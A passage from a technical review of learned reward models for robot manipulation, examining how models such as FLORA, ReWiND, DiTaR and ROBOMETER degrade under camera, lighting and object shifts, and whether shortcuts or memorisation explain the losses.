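ReWiND-CT keeps roughly three quarters or more of its reward rank under each shift, but its reward difference, the gap between its scores for success and failure, shrinks from 0.16 to 0.03 or 0.04. With a gap this small, a modest error in scoring a single execution is enough to put a failure above a success. FLORA's reward difference also shrinks, from 0.80 to 0.46 under the position and viewpoint shifts and to 0.32 with changed objects.

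Xu and colleagues also trained new policies under each shift on two of the tasks, pressing a button from above and pulling a lever, without retraining the reward models. Averaged over three runs, policies trained with FLORA reached high success rates under all three shifts, while those trained with the image-based rewards mostly failed. The published score curves for the lever task suggest one reason, which is that LIV-FT and ReWiND no longer separated partial successes from random motion after the camera had turned.

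### Opening a box with a real arm

On a Franka arm, the researchers tested these changes on the task of opening a box with a hinged lid. They again left the reward models unchanged, trained a new policy for 30 minutes in each changed scene, and counted its successes in 20 attempts. They moved the box by 5 by 5 cm and by 10 by 10 cm, changed the camera's angle by nearly 45 degrees, and substituted two boxes that differed from the original in colour, texture and size but opened in the same way.

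| Scene | Training time | ReWiND-CT | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 minutes | 8/20 | 20/20 |
| Original | 40 minutes | 20/20 | 20/20 |
| Box moved 5 × 5 cm | 30 minutes | 10/20 | 20/20 |
| Box moved 10 × 10 cm | 30 minutes | 0/20 | 19/20 |
| Camera turned | 30 minutes | 2/20 | 15/20 |
| New box 1 | 30 minutes | 0/20 | 18/20 |
| New box 2 | 30 minutes | 0/20 | 17/20 |

Policies trained with only a sparse reward never succeeded in any of these scenes, including the original, so the box is hard to open without graded feedback. FLORA's results also show that the changed scenes were not too difficult for a policy to master in half an hour.

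ReWiND-CT's loss is harder to establish because Xu and colleagues measured the original scene after 20, 40 and 60 minutes but not after 30. The 30-minute count there would probably have been between 8 and 20 successes, so the 10 successes with the slightly moved box could mean a large loss or none. The counts of 0 and 2 are below even the 20-minute count, so the loss in those scenes is very likely real.

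A policy with no successes after 30 minutes may be learning slowly, even if the reward is useful. On a peg-insertion task in the same study, with no shift, the sparse reward produced 0 successes out of 20 after 20 minutes, 0 after 40, and 8 after an hour. FLORA's policy for unscrewing a light bulb went from 0 to 3 to 9 successes over the same intervals. Policies already learned more slowly with ReWiND-CT in the original scene, so a further slowdown could leave them with no successes at the 30-minute limit. Training the policies for the full hour after the shift would have distinguished slow learning from a useless reward.

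Chance also affects the results, since a policy that succeeds 14 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent probability of failing 20 attempts in a row. Repeated attempts by one trained policy also don't show how much the results would vary if the policy were trained again. These uncertainties matter little for the contrast between 0 and 19 successes, but they make the table a poor guide to which shift does the most harm.

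### Did the image-based models memorise pixels?

Xu and colleagues attribute the losses to visual overfitting. If they mean that the model memorised its training examples, most of the loss of accuracy should already appear in the unshifted test, because the executions in that test were not in the training set.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish shortcuts from overfitting. An overfitted rule works on the training images but fails on new images from the same source, while a shortcut works on both and fails only when the test data differ systematically from the training data. In their toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. Because the network has learned locations, it does well on new pictures of that kind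 but falls to chance accuracy once the researchers break the link between shape and location.

By this standard, LIV-FT, VLC and ReWiND-CT seem more likely to have learned a shortcut than to have memorised examples, because their process alignment was between 0.78 and 0.89 on new executions and fell when the scene changed systematically. However, the standard does not fully separate the two explanations. A model that had stored its five demonstrations frame by frame could also do well on a similar sixth one by returning the label of the most similar stored frame.

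VLC's reward rank was 0.01 before any shift, so its rewards did not distinguish good executions from bad ones even in familiar surroundings. This failure can't be due to a change of camera or position, and probably comes from the training data. Alakuijala and colleagues had trained VLC on 2,000 successful videos, 40 for each of Meta-World's 50 tasks, and on 1,600 failures that they made by replacing many of the demonstrator's actions with random ones. Xu and colleagues trained it on five successes per task and no failures.

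Alakuijala and colleagues had themselves warned against leaving out failures, because a model can match a video to its caption by recognising the objects, whether or not the robot completes the task. All 30 of a task's test executions show the same objects, so a model that only recognised them would produce a reward rank near zero. When trained on about 2,900 videos of 40 of the tasks, failures included, VLC picked the one successful execution out of six 80 per cent of the time on tasks it had never seen, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. In the ReWiND study, Zhang and colleagues trained VLC on five successes for each of 20 tasks, and its reward rank for attempts at new but visually similar tasks was −0.18. Two separate studies that trained VLC on small sets of successes therefore found a weak reward rank.

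Memorised pixels don't easily explain LIV-FT's results either. The model was trained on the same five demonstrations, from the same camera, and its reward rank barely changed when the camera turned. Its process alignment and reward difference fell, so the shift affected its scores but had little effect on how it ranked whole executions.

FLORA is the most informative case, because its reward rank fell under the position shift even though its program receives no pixels. Earlier in the system, a vision network finds the gripper and the objects in the first frame by their appearance, and its errors could account for part of the fall. But other changes had effects of similar size. When people instead of a language model labelled the stages of each demonstration, reward rank under the position shift rose from 0.57 to 0.68. With three demonstrations instead of five, it dropped to 0.42.

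The quality of the demonstrations mattered even more. On the lever-pulling task, Xu and colleagues trained FLORA on five noisy demonstrations and tested it with shifted positions. Process alignment was a perfect 1.00. Reward rank, however, was 0.13, compared with 0.92 for the reference version trained on clean demonstrations. So a reward can fail badly under a position shift for reasons unrelated to how the training images look.

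A position shift changes the image and also puts the robot in states that the demonstrations never covered. Even a reward fitted to exact coordinates instead of images could fail in those states. Turning the camera or repainting an object leaves the task's physical state unchanged, so the viewpoint shift is a cleaner test of dependence on appearance. The object shift is a less clean test than the viewpoint shift because the objects also changed size.

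Under the viewpoint shift, ReWiND-CT's process alignment fell from 0.89 to 0.65 and its reward difference from 0.16 to 0.03. This is the study's best evidence that a visual reward depends on how the training images looked, but it doesn't show that the model stored those images. A rule based on the gripper's column in the image, like the one in the earlier invented example, would also fail when the camera turned, even though it stores no demonstrations. Turning the camera can also hide information while both objects stay in view, for instance by lining up the gripper and the lid so that the gap between them no longer shows.

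### What would isolate memorisation

A usable definition already exists. *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning* (2023) restates one that Feldman proposed in 2020. Take a training example with input x and label y. Its memorisation is

P(correct on x, trained with the example) − P(correct on x, trained without it)

where the probabilities run over the randomness of training. An example that the model gets right only if it has seen it scores close to 1. An example that the model can work out from the others scores close to 0.

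A reward model predicts a number, so its average error can replace the probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained on five demonstrations has an average error of 0.02 on the third one, which rises to 0.15 after retraining on the other four. Some of this 0.13 gap may reflect lost coverage, since the third demonstration may have been the only one with the object on the left. Replacing that demonstration with a new recording of the object in almost the same position, instead of just removing it, would avoid the loss of coverage. For a large dataset, such estimates can require retraining hundreds or thousands of models. Five demonstrations would need five extra models for each of a few random seeds.

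Zhang and colleagues ran a rough version of this test for a different purpose. They retrained ReWiND without any of its 100 Meta-World demonstrations, leaving only Open X-Embodiment recordings. The model's score for ranking attempts at new tasks fell from 0.82 to 0.18, so the demonstrations had taught it something that applied to new tasks. Process alignment fell from 1.00 to 0.55 on the 100 demonstrations but only from 0.79 to 0.77 on demonstrations of new tasks, which suggests that, on this measure, the model had learned mainly about its own training videos. Measuring how much of the perfect score came from memorised recordings would require new demonstrations of the original 20 tasks.

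It would also help to know what pure memorisation predicts, and research on robot policies offers a way to find out. He (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, argues that diffusion policies, which generate a whole sequence of actions at once, in effect find the training image closest to the current one and replay the actions that went with it. Given pictures of cats and dogs, such a policy still produced an action sequence from its training data. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) builds the lookup explicitly. From 1,693 demonstrations it stores about 137,000 observations, each with the actions that followed, and it chooses actions for a new observation q by retrieving the stored entries i with the smallest distance

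d(q, i) = Σ (w / s) · d_r(q, i)

The sum runs over several kinds of input r, including the camera images, the robot's state, the instruction and the time elapsed in the episode. Each has its own weight w and a constant s that puts it on the same scale as the others.

The same lookup would work for rewards if each entry stored a progress label instead of actions. The lookup would ignore elapsed time if its weight were set to zero. If a trained reward model made the same errors as the lookup on hundreds of frames from shifted scenes, memorisation would be a good explanation of its behaviour. The comparison has to cover many frames because a single progress score, such as 0.6 for a picture of a cat, could come from almost any rule, whereas a long action sequence copied from the training data is recognisable as a copy.

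Tests should use the same executions before and after a shift wherever possible. Xu and colleagues assembled a separate test set for each shift, so a change in the average may partly reflect different executions. Li and colleagues avoided this in their camera tests by rendering the same execution from a second viewpoint. Moving an object necessarily changes the execution, but a researcher can then make the cues conflict, for example by sending the gripper to the object's old position. If the model still gives a high score, that score depends on the arm or the model's stored frames rather than on the object.

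Distinguishing memorisation of individual recordings from a shortcut based on the arm's position requires varying the training data. More demonstrations from the same narrow range of positions should weaken memorisation but leave the shortcut intact. A wider range of positions, with the same number of demonstrations, should weaken the shortcut. Xu and colleagues varied both the number and the spread of demonstrations for FLORA, but they trained each image-based model on only one set.

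## What happens to the score when only the camera or the lighting changes?

If two cameras record one execution, or if the execution appears under two kinds of light, a visual reward should give both recordings the same score, as a state-based reward does. Write I_v(s) for the image that camera v takes of state s, and R for the reward model. The requirement is

R(I_v(s)) = R(I_w(s))

for every state s and every pair of cameras v and w. If the two sides differ, at least one score is wrong. Unlike a moved object, a new camera changes neither the execution nor the state.

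The equation doesn't show which of the two scores is wrong, and a model that always returns 0.5 satisfies it. A test of invariance therefore needs a second test of whether the score responds to the task at all, such as the scrambled and reversed clips described earlier. The same method works for changes in wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) keeps 2,390 executions fixed and rewords their instructions, using 21,673 paraphrases. In one example, a reward model gives the same video opposite scores for two wordings of the same goal.

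### Unfamiliar views and hidden evidence

A reward model may give the wrong score because a view looks unlike its training images, even though everything that matters is visible. The score can also change because the view lacks the evidence, either because something blocks it or because the important distance lies along the line of sight. Only the first problem is related to memorised images or shortcuts.

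How much the image changes as a gripper approaches a cube depends on the camera's line of sight. In this example, the gripper starts 20 cm from the cube, and the camera has a focal length of 500 pixels, as in the earlier examples. Seen from the side at a distance of 1 m, the gap shrinks from 100 pixels to 0. If the camera is instead behind the gripper, the gripper moves straight away from the lens. With both objects 5 cm to one side of the camera's axis, the cube, at a depth of 1 m, appears 25 pixels from the image center, and the gripper, at 0.8 m, appears 31 pixels from it. The 20 cm gap then covers only 6 pixels, or less than one pixel when the image is reduced to 64 pixels wide.

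Tu and colleagues give the example of a cube stacked on another cube, which can look much like a cube standing behind it. Suppose that a stacked cube means progress of 1, a cube behind means 0.6, and the two are equally common among images that look like this. The score that minimizes expected squared error is then 0.8. From the side, the stack is clearly visible and the right score is 1. The same stack therefore gets different scores from the two views, even though the model has done as well as each image allows.

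Turning a camera in place helps show whether a score changed because the model misread the image or because the camera lost sight of something relevant. The lens stays where it was, so nothing new can block its view, and the picture only shifts within the frame. If the relevant objects stay in the frame, a changed score means the model has misread the image. Lighting changes are similar, unless they leave something too dark or too bright to see. Moving the camera to another place can cause either kind of error.

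A reward model's score can change with the camera even when the model hasn't memorised demonstrations. *RMTL* (Ateş, Kahraman and Topal, 2026) used a general vision-language model to reward a simulated Fetch arm for picking up a cube, without training the model on demonstrations of the task. The model's scores for a single instant differed substantially across six cameras. This example doesn't show how much of the difference came from the model misreading the images, because the gripper can hide the cube from some of the cameras.

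### Four reward models under a turned camera and changed light

Li and colleagues tested four reward models: DiTaR (their own), Diffusion Reward, VIPER and ReWiND. They took videos of expert executions from Meta-World and from real robots, altered the camera's pose or the lighting, and measured how much the average reward changed from the unaltered video. The table gives the size of that change as a percentage, so 0 means perfect invariance.

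| Videos | Change | DiTaR | Diffusion Reward | VIPER | ReWiND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | Camera pose shift | 24.3 | 42.8 | 44.6 | 59.5 |
| Meta-World | Camera yaw of 8° | 28.3 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 55.0 |
| Meta-World | Heavy lighting change | 19.4 | 39.3 | 49.7 | 30.1 |
| Real robots | Camera pose shift | 4.2 | 32.3 | 10.2 | 60.8 |
| Real robots | Camera yaw of 8° | 4.3 | 34.7 | 16.1 | 30.0 |
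| Real robots | Heavy lighting change | 1.6 | 21.0 | 29.5 | 10.2 |

Turning the example camera 8 degrees left or right in place (yaw) moves an object at the centre of the image by 500 × tan 8° = 70 pixels, about 11 per cent of the image's width. Such a turn hides almost nothing, but it changed ReWiND's average reward by more than half in Meta-World. This result is the study's best evidence that the model misinterprets visible information, rather than lacking the information it needs.

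DiTaR had the smallest change in every row, but its reward still changed by 24 to 28 per cent in Meta-World when only the camera changed.

VIPER was the only model whose score changed more with the lighting than with either camera change on both kinds of video. This is probably because it scores how likely the whole next frame is, and a lighting change alters most of the pixels in that frame. ReWiND, which uses features from a pretrained vision network, had scores that changed much less with the lighting than with the camera. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found a similar contrast in six robot policies, which largely kept their performance when the lighting changed but averaged only 58 per cent success when the camera changed.

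Li and colleagues also turned the camera by larger angles in ManiSkill, for DiTaR and ReWiND only.

| Camera yaw | 4° | 8° | 16° | 24° | 32° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND's change divided by DiTaR's | 3.8 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 |
| Videos in which DiTaR changed less | 82% | 86% | 86% | 100% | 100% |

These ratios compare the two models but don't measure how far either reward moved. The largest angles may also mix the two causes of error. With the example's camera, a 32-degree turn moves an object from the centre of the image to 312 pixels away, and the edge is only 320 pixels from the centre, so part of the scene would leave the frame.

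Li and colleagues also rendered the same ManiSkill executions from a second camera. DiTaR's reward changed by 3.2 per cent and ReWiND's by 18.5 per cent.

### Why the percentages don't settle which model is best

DiTaR's advantage may come from its design, its training data or both, because the four models were trained on different data. For the simulated tasks, Li and colleagues trained VIPER, Diffusion Reward and ReWiND on expert videos of the tasks themselves. They trained DiTaR on a far broader collection. Real-robot video from three large datasets, with different robots and camera positions, made up 95 per cent of it, and Meta-World and ManiSkill supplied 2.5 per cent each. Training ReWiND on the same collection would help to separate the effects of design and data.

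DiTaR was much steadier on real videos than in Meta-World, which the mix of data might also explain. But it was also steady in ManiSkill's second-camera test, even though ManiSkill's share of the data was as small as Meta-World's.

A percentage change also depends on where a score has its zero. A reward that rises from 0.2 to 0.3 increases by 50 per cent. If 1 is added to every reward, the same rise, now from 1.2 to 1.3, is only 8 per cent, although both versions favour the same policy in episodes of fixed length. VIPER's reward is the logarithm of a probability, which has no natural zero for this purpose. In one Meta-World example, where the camera zoomed in by a factor of 1.25, VIPER's average reward changed by 314 per cent, compared with 42 for ReWiND, 34 for Diffusion Reward and 1.4 for DiTaR. The size of VIPER's figure may be due as much to the scale of its reward as to its sensitivity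 to zoom.

A change in the average reward doesn't show whether the model still ranks executions correctly either. In this example with invented scores, new view A halves every score and new view B swaps two of them:

| Execution | Original view | New view A | New view B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Partial success | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Random motion | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

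View A changes the average by 50 per cent but doesn't change the ranking. Under view B, the average stays the same, but the near miss scores higher than the success. Li and colleagues tested visual changes only on expert executions, so their percentages can't distinguish these cases. In the zoom example, ReWiND's reward was lower than before but still rose as the task advanced, which is closer to view A.

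In *ProgressLM*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured the level and the order separately. They showed general vision-language models a demonstration as a series of key frames, plus one image from partway through the task, and asked how much of the task was complete. The image came from either the demonstration's camera or a different one. Their test is less strict than Li and colleagues' because it compares averages over two groups of images instead of scoring one execution twice. In the table, lower error is better, and the rank correlation compares predicted with true progress within each execution.

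| Model | Error, same camera | Error, other camera | Rank correlation, same camera | Rank correlation, other camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.6 | 20.5 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 15.9 | 21.9 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 16.8 | 30.9 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 21.4 | 45.7 | 0.73 | 0.29 |

Error increased by almost the same amount for GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-32B, but only GPT-5 kept its ordering. How much the scores shift is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model loses its ordering, at least within an execution.

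How engineers use the reward determines whether a shift in its level does harm. If the camera stays in its new position and every score drops by half, the best policy under the learned reward alone stays the same. But most of these systems add a sparse success reward, and halving the learned part changes the balance between the two. The harm is greater if the camera moves during an episode and the reward is the difference between successive scores, because each camera movement then looks like progress or a setback. *MARVL* (2026) switched cameras at random every five steps during a correct execution, and the score from an unmodified vision-language model fluctuated drastically.

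### Seventeen cameras around a table

Tu and colleagues compared a model's scores with progress computed from the state, which shows whether a score is right and not only whether it has moved. They used four ManiSkill tasks: picking up a cube, pushing a cube, stacking two cubes, and inserting a peg into the side of a box. Each task had 120 test executions, filmed by 17 simulated cameras. Apart from one standard camera, these formed four groups of four:

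- **Familiar angles** lie within the range of the training cameras, which stood anywhere up to 90 degrees to either side of a central direction.
- **Edge angles** and **far angles** lie outside that range, by between 1 and 61 degrees.
- **Narrow views** have a smaller field of view, so that objects look larger.

The researchers tested the original ROBOMETER, which Liang and colleagues had trained on recordings chosen partly for their variety of viewpoints. They also tested a version that they had fine-tuned separately on images of each task. The table gives the average absolute error in predicted progress when the model receives images from one camera at a time.

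| Task | Model | Familiar | Edge | Far | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickCube | Original | 0.202 | 0.204 | 0.194 | 0.216 |
| | Fine-tuned | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.099 | 0.117 |
| PushCube | Original | 0.242 | 0.234 | 0.262 | 0.245 |
| | Fine-tuned | 0.074 | 0.097 | 0.163 | 0.074 |
| StackCube | Original | 0.284 | 0.286 | 0.295 | 0.302 |
| | Fine-tuned | 0.140 | 0.153 | 0.135 | 0.141 |
| PegInsertionSide | Original | 0.161 | 0.175 | 0.155 | 0.168 |
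| | Fine-tuned | 0.059 | 0.089 | 0.112 | 0.052 |

If true progress were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that always output 0.5 would have an error of 0.25. The original ROBOMETER does little better than that on PushCube, and worse on StackCube. Its error is about the same for every group of cameras. The "familiar" angles were seen only in fine-tuning, so there was no reason to expect the original to do better on them. Part of its error may also come from a difference in scale, since it was trained to predict progress based on elapsed time and this test measures progress from the state. It still puts moments partly in the right order, with a Kendall's τ between 0.44 and 0.59 across all the groups.

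Fine-tuning reduced the error in every group, but on two tasks the improvement depended heavily on the camera angle. On PushCube, the error more than doubled between familiar and far cameras, from 0.074 to 0.163. On PegInsertionSide, it nearly doubled, from 0.059 to 0.112. On PickCube and StackCube, it was slightly lower from the far cameras.

The direction of the movement may explain part of this. Walking around a table doesn't change how far a lifted cube seems to rise, but it does change which way a pushed cube seems to go. Let the camera look down at an angle φ from a distance Z, and let θ be its angle around the table, with θ = 0 where the cube comes straight towards it. Ignoring small changes of depth, a movement of length L shifts the cube in the image as follows:

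- Lift: fL cos φ / Z upwards
- Push: fL sin φ cos θ / Z downwards

With f = 500, Z = 1 m, φ = 30° and L = 20 cm, the lift covers 87 pixels from every side. The push covers 50 pixels downwards at θ = 0°, 25 at 60° and none at 90°. At 120° it covers 25 pixels upwards. If all the training cameras stood within 90° of the push direction, the rule "lower in the image means further along" would hold for all of them but reverse beyond 90°. A model could therefore learn this shortcut even from a wide variety of training cameras.

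The fine-tuned model can't have relied on that rule alone. On PushCube, its Kendall's τ fell from 0.82 at familiar angles to 0.71 at far ones, so it still ordered most moments correctly. A reversed rule would have produced a negative τ. The rule might still have been one of several cues, and testing the model on pushes in different directions would show whether the drop depends on direction.

Differences in camera elevation complicate the comparison between tasks. In the familiar group, the cameras looked down at 20 to 36 degrees on PickCube and at 36 to 43 degrees on PegInsertionSide. When an object moves horizontally toward or away from a camera angled down by φ, the movement is shortened in the image to sin φ of its length, which is 34 per cent at 20 degrees and 68 per cent at 43 degrees. Images from PickCube's familiar cameras may therefore have been harder to read, which would raise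 the error there and make the error from the far cameras look smaller by comparison. Groups with matching elevations would separate the effects of the two angles.

Tu and colleagues also used the edge and far groups when choosing which version of the model to keep during fine-tuning. They kept the version with the lowest error on separate validation executions, seen from cameras that included both groups. The fine-tuned models reached their lowest validation error within 8,000 training steps, after which it rose. The choice therefore favoured versions that happened to do well from those angles, and the error from a truly new angle could be higher. Only the narrow views played no part in the choice. The fine-tuned model did about as well on them as on familiar angles, but a narrower field of view only enlarges the picture and doesn't change the direction from which the camera sees the scene.

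A model can also have similar error from every camera angle and still score states inaccurately. On PickCube, the fine-tuned model's predictions for the same state had a standard deviation of 0.041 to 0.057 across cameras, while its average error was about 0.10, so much of the error was common to all the views. Part of the reason could be that a single view doesn't show all the evidence the model needs. Tu and colleagues trained an image-only model to process two camera views together, and its error from PickCube's far angles was 0.037, compared with 0.099 for the fine-tuned model with one camera. But one of the two cameras always stayed in the same place, so the joint model may have gained from a constant view as well as from extra evidence. All these figures come from single training runs, so differences of about 0.01 may be due to chance.

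### Views that do not show the outcome

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, directly tested the effect of hidden evidence with 1,117 videos of real robots. Annotators marked whether each camera view showed enough to judge the task. The view was sufficient in 715 videos, partly sufficient in 374 and insufficient in 28, so more than a third left out something important. The researchers then compared 347 of these incomplete views with a sufficient view of the same execution.

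The test checked whether the model's score moved in the right direction at each one-second step in which the task's true progress changed. The measure is Macro-F1, which averages a model's accuracy at detecting rises and at detecting falls, so that the much more common rises don't dominate. A model that always answers "rising" scores 0.47 on the full set of videos. Of 26 reward models and general vision-language models, 24 did worse with the reduced views. The larger version of RynnValue fell from 0.57 to 0.44, ROBOMETER from 0.58 to 0.53, and RoboReward from 0.25 to 0.19. Some of the drop may come from models misreading the images, because a view that hides the outcome, such as one from the robot's wrist, may also be less familiar to them.

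In one successful execution, a robot opened a drawer, put a bottle opener inside and closed the drawer. The front camera showed every step, but the wrist camera faced the front of the drawer and missed the placement. Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model, scored final progress at 1.00 from the front view and 0.04 from the wrist view, so it scored a success it couldn't see as a failure. The wrist view didn't show whether the task had succeeded or failed, but none of the models in the study had a way to report insufficient evidence.

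Models also make the opposite error, reporting progress when there is none. The researchers showed seven general-purpose models pairs of consecutive images from 22 videos that did not show the task, and required them to choose between progress and regress. Six of the seven chose progress in 55 to 99 per cent of cases.

Some reward models estimate their own reliability. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) derives a confidence measure because its authors expect predictions to get worse when something blocks the view. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives no new reward when the robot's recent motion matches a reference demonstration too weakly. A weak match could result from a hidden object, an unfamiliar view or a real failure. Liang, Lin and colleagues note that nobody has tested RARM's safeguard against labels of what the camera shows.

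Extra cameras can supply the evidence missing from the main view. Five models in the study accept several views as separate inputs. Four are versions of Robo-Dopamine, which compares two moments of an execution, and the fifth is SOLE-R1, which generates written reasoning before giving a score. All five did better with a reduced view in the main input and other cameras' views in the remaining inputs than with a sufficient view alone. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit for Robo-Dopamine, because the single-camera test fed the same image into three inputs meant for different cameras.

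The same study also separated misreading from the effect of hidden evidence. On 18 clips, the researchers gave seven models the same set of camera views but changed which camera filled the main input. For every model, the predicted direction of progress then matched the original prediction less often than when the researchers reran the original input, with the share of matches lower by 0.10 to 0.49. The models' answers therefore depended on how the images were arranged, even though all the same views were available.

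Averaging the scores from several cameras is a simple way to handle disagreement between them, and Ateş and colleagues do this with their six views. Averaging smooths the signal but doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Tu and colleagues scored 30 PickCube executions with the original ROBOMETER from five cameras. The best camera's scores had a correlation of 0.788 with true progress. Averaging them with the worst camera's scores reduced the correlation to 0.434, and averaging all five gave 0.501.

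A short calculation shows how bad the worst camera must have been. Suppose two cameras' scores vary equally widely and are unrelated to each other. If their correlations with progress are ρ₁ and ρ₂, their average has a correlation of

(ρ₁ + ρ₂) / √2

With ρ₁ = 0.788 and a second camera that gives pure noise (ρ₂ = 0), the result is 0.56, which is higher than the measured 0.434. Under these assumptions, the measured value implies that the worst camera's scores tended to fall as the robot made progress, with a correlation of about −0.17. The measured value could also be this low because the worst camera's scores varied more widely than the best camera's.

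Giving more weight to the cameras with the clearest view did not reliably help. On PegInsertionSide, weighting the cameras by visibility gave a correlation of 0.646, compared with 0.743 for equal weights. Evidently, a clear view doesn't guarantee that the model can interpret it.

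## Do larger and more varied training sets remove the problem?

Xu and colleagues gave their image-based models at most five demonstrations of each task, so the failures might come from too little data. Training on more cube positions and camera angles would expose the models to scenes where the shortcuts described earlier, such as basing the score on the gripper's column in the image, give wrong answers. After thousands of scenes, few such shortcuts should still fit the data. Liang and colleagues similarly argue that small models trained for one task tend to overfit to the look of their domain.

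More varied training data helps less if the variety lies only between laboratories. A large network could recognise the laboratory from the background and apply a separate rule to each. Lee and colleagues note that many public robot datasets are repetitive, with most demonstrations from a single scene, so they took at most 1,200 episodes from each dataset.

Other shortcuts hold in every laboratory. Liang and colleagues found that most operators stop recording only after the arm has moved partly or fully back to its resting pose. If the labels come from elapsed time, a withdrawing arm counts as progress whatever has happened to the object. To correct this, they watched ten recordings from each source, estimated when the task was usually complete, and set progress to 1 from that point on. But if every recording shows a success, a withdrawing arm still always means that the task is done, and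 only recordings of failed attempts can provide counterexamples.

When a model is tested on many robots and scenes, the position, camera, robot and task may all change together, and the average error then doesn't show which change increased the error. Only the oldest study in this section changed the camera, or added objects, while keeping the robot and task the same.

### A hundred thousand demonstrations from one camera

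*Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) used data from a real Panda arm that inserted or removed small, medium and large gears in a basket. Operators recorded 101,789 demonstrations, and people marked the frames in which each task was complete. All the training images came from a camera at the front of the basket.

The researchers trained a separate small image network, pre-trained on ordinary photographs, for each of the six tasks. They also fine-tuned Flamingo, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, on all six tasks together. They tested both with a camera at the back of the basket and, separately, with two pegs and a board added to the scene. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Each figure is an average over the three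 gear sizes.

| Test | Insert: small networks | Insert: Flamingo | Remove: small networks | Remove: Flamingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual camera | 98.5% | 95.1% | 98.1% | 84.2% |
| Back camera | 60.7% | 90.2% | 70.8% | 77.3% |
| Extra objects | 81.9% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 83.6% |

The small networks had plenty of data and image augmentation, but the one for inserting the large gear was right only 50.9 per cent of the time from the back camera. A large amount of data without variety therefore did not solve the problem. The errors can't be mainly due to the camera's view being blocked, because Flamingo judged insertions correctly about 90 per cent of the time from the same camera.

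Du and colleagues suggest that Flamingo held up better because it was pre-trained on diverse images and text. That is plausible, but Flamingo was also much larger, and it judged eight-frame clips while the small networks judged single images. The drop from the 98 per cent score with the usual camera may also be exaggerated, because the test set for that camera included all the training episodes and some of that score could reflect memorization.

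Varied data didn't prevent memorisation either. Du and colleagues also fine-tuned Flamingo on Ego4D, a collection of videos that people filmed with wearable cameras during everyday activities. The fine-tuned model classified 99 per cent of the training clips correctly but only 62 per cent of clips from new videos, compared with 50 per cent without fine-tuning.

### How RoboReward makes failures out of successes

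Nearly all the recordings in Open X-Embodiment are successful demonstrations, so a model that always gave the top score would fit them almost perfectly. Lee and colleagues score each episode by its final state. A score of 5 means it meets every requirement of the instruction, 4 means it misses a minor one, 3 means it misses a major one or several, 2 means it shows only a small change towards the goal, and 1 means it shows no relevant change. They then create examples with lower scores from the successful videos.

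One method, relabelling, keeps the video and changes the instruction. GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans four commands that it would satisfy to different degrees. A text-only model writes the commands, and GPT-5 mini checks them and rejects inconsistent sets. If the robot has put a pepper in a pot on the stove, "place pepper in the shelf" gets partial credit because the robot moved the pepper, while "clean the pot on the stove" gets none. The other method, clipping, keeps the instruction and cuts the video short.

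Lee and colleagues added RoboArena, a collection of real trials of robot policies. People had scored the trials from 0 to 100, and many were failures. The training set came to 45,072 examples.

Relabelling stops a model from scoring a video by its images alone, because the same images have a score of 5 with one instruction and 1 with another. Clipping does less to prevent shortcuts, because a clip that ends early also shows the arm at an earlier point in its motion, and the model can use the arm's position to predict the score. Neither method adds new object positions or camera angles.

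The added labels still made a large difference on the study's own benchmark. The four-billion-parameter model's average error was 1.450 points without relabelling or clipping, 1.075 with relabelling alone, and 0.845 with both. All three versions learned from the same original recordings, so the gain came from the labels and not from new scenes. However, most of the benchmark's failures come from the same procedure as the training failures. On the RoboArena part, where people scored real robot failures, the error was 0.806 with the artificial failures and 0.797 without them.

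### RoboRewardBench

The benchmark, RoboRewardBench, contains 2,831 episodes in 23 subsets, one for each source. A person checked every label. Each of 22 models watches an episode, reads the instruction and gives a score from 1 to 5. The measure is the mean absolute error

MAE = (1/N) Σ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|

where r̂ᵢ is the model's score for episode i, rᵢ is the correct score and N is the number of episodes. The overall figure is the plain average of the 23 subsets' errors. If all five scores were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2.

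| Rank | Model | Overall | RoboArena | Best subset | Worst subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 | 0.100 | 1.394 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 | 0.158 | 1.592 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 | 0.211 | 1.366 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 | 0.330 | 1.933 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 | 0.283 | 1.789 |
| 7 | Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 | 0.420 | 1.423 |
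| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 | 0.300 | 2.070 |
| 22 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 | 1.320 | 2.733 |

Each model's error varies more across subsets than most models differ from one another. GPT-5's error is 0.310 on Austin Sirius, where a Franka arm inserts coffee capsules and gears, but 1.366 on a set where two arms reach for a towel and unfold it. Some of the extremes come from small samples, and GPT-5's best subset has only 19 episodes.

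RoboReward 8B is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL 8B, so comparing the two shows the effect of its broad training. The average error fell, with lower error on 19 subsets, the same error on one and higher error on three. On Austin VIOLA, a set of household tasks, the error rose from 0.700 to 1.200, even though the training data included 167 examples from that source.

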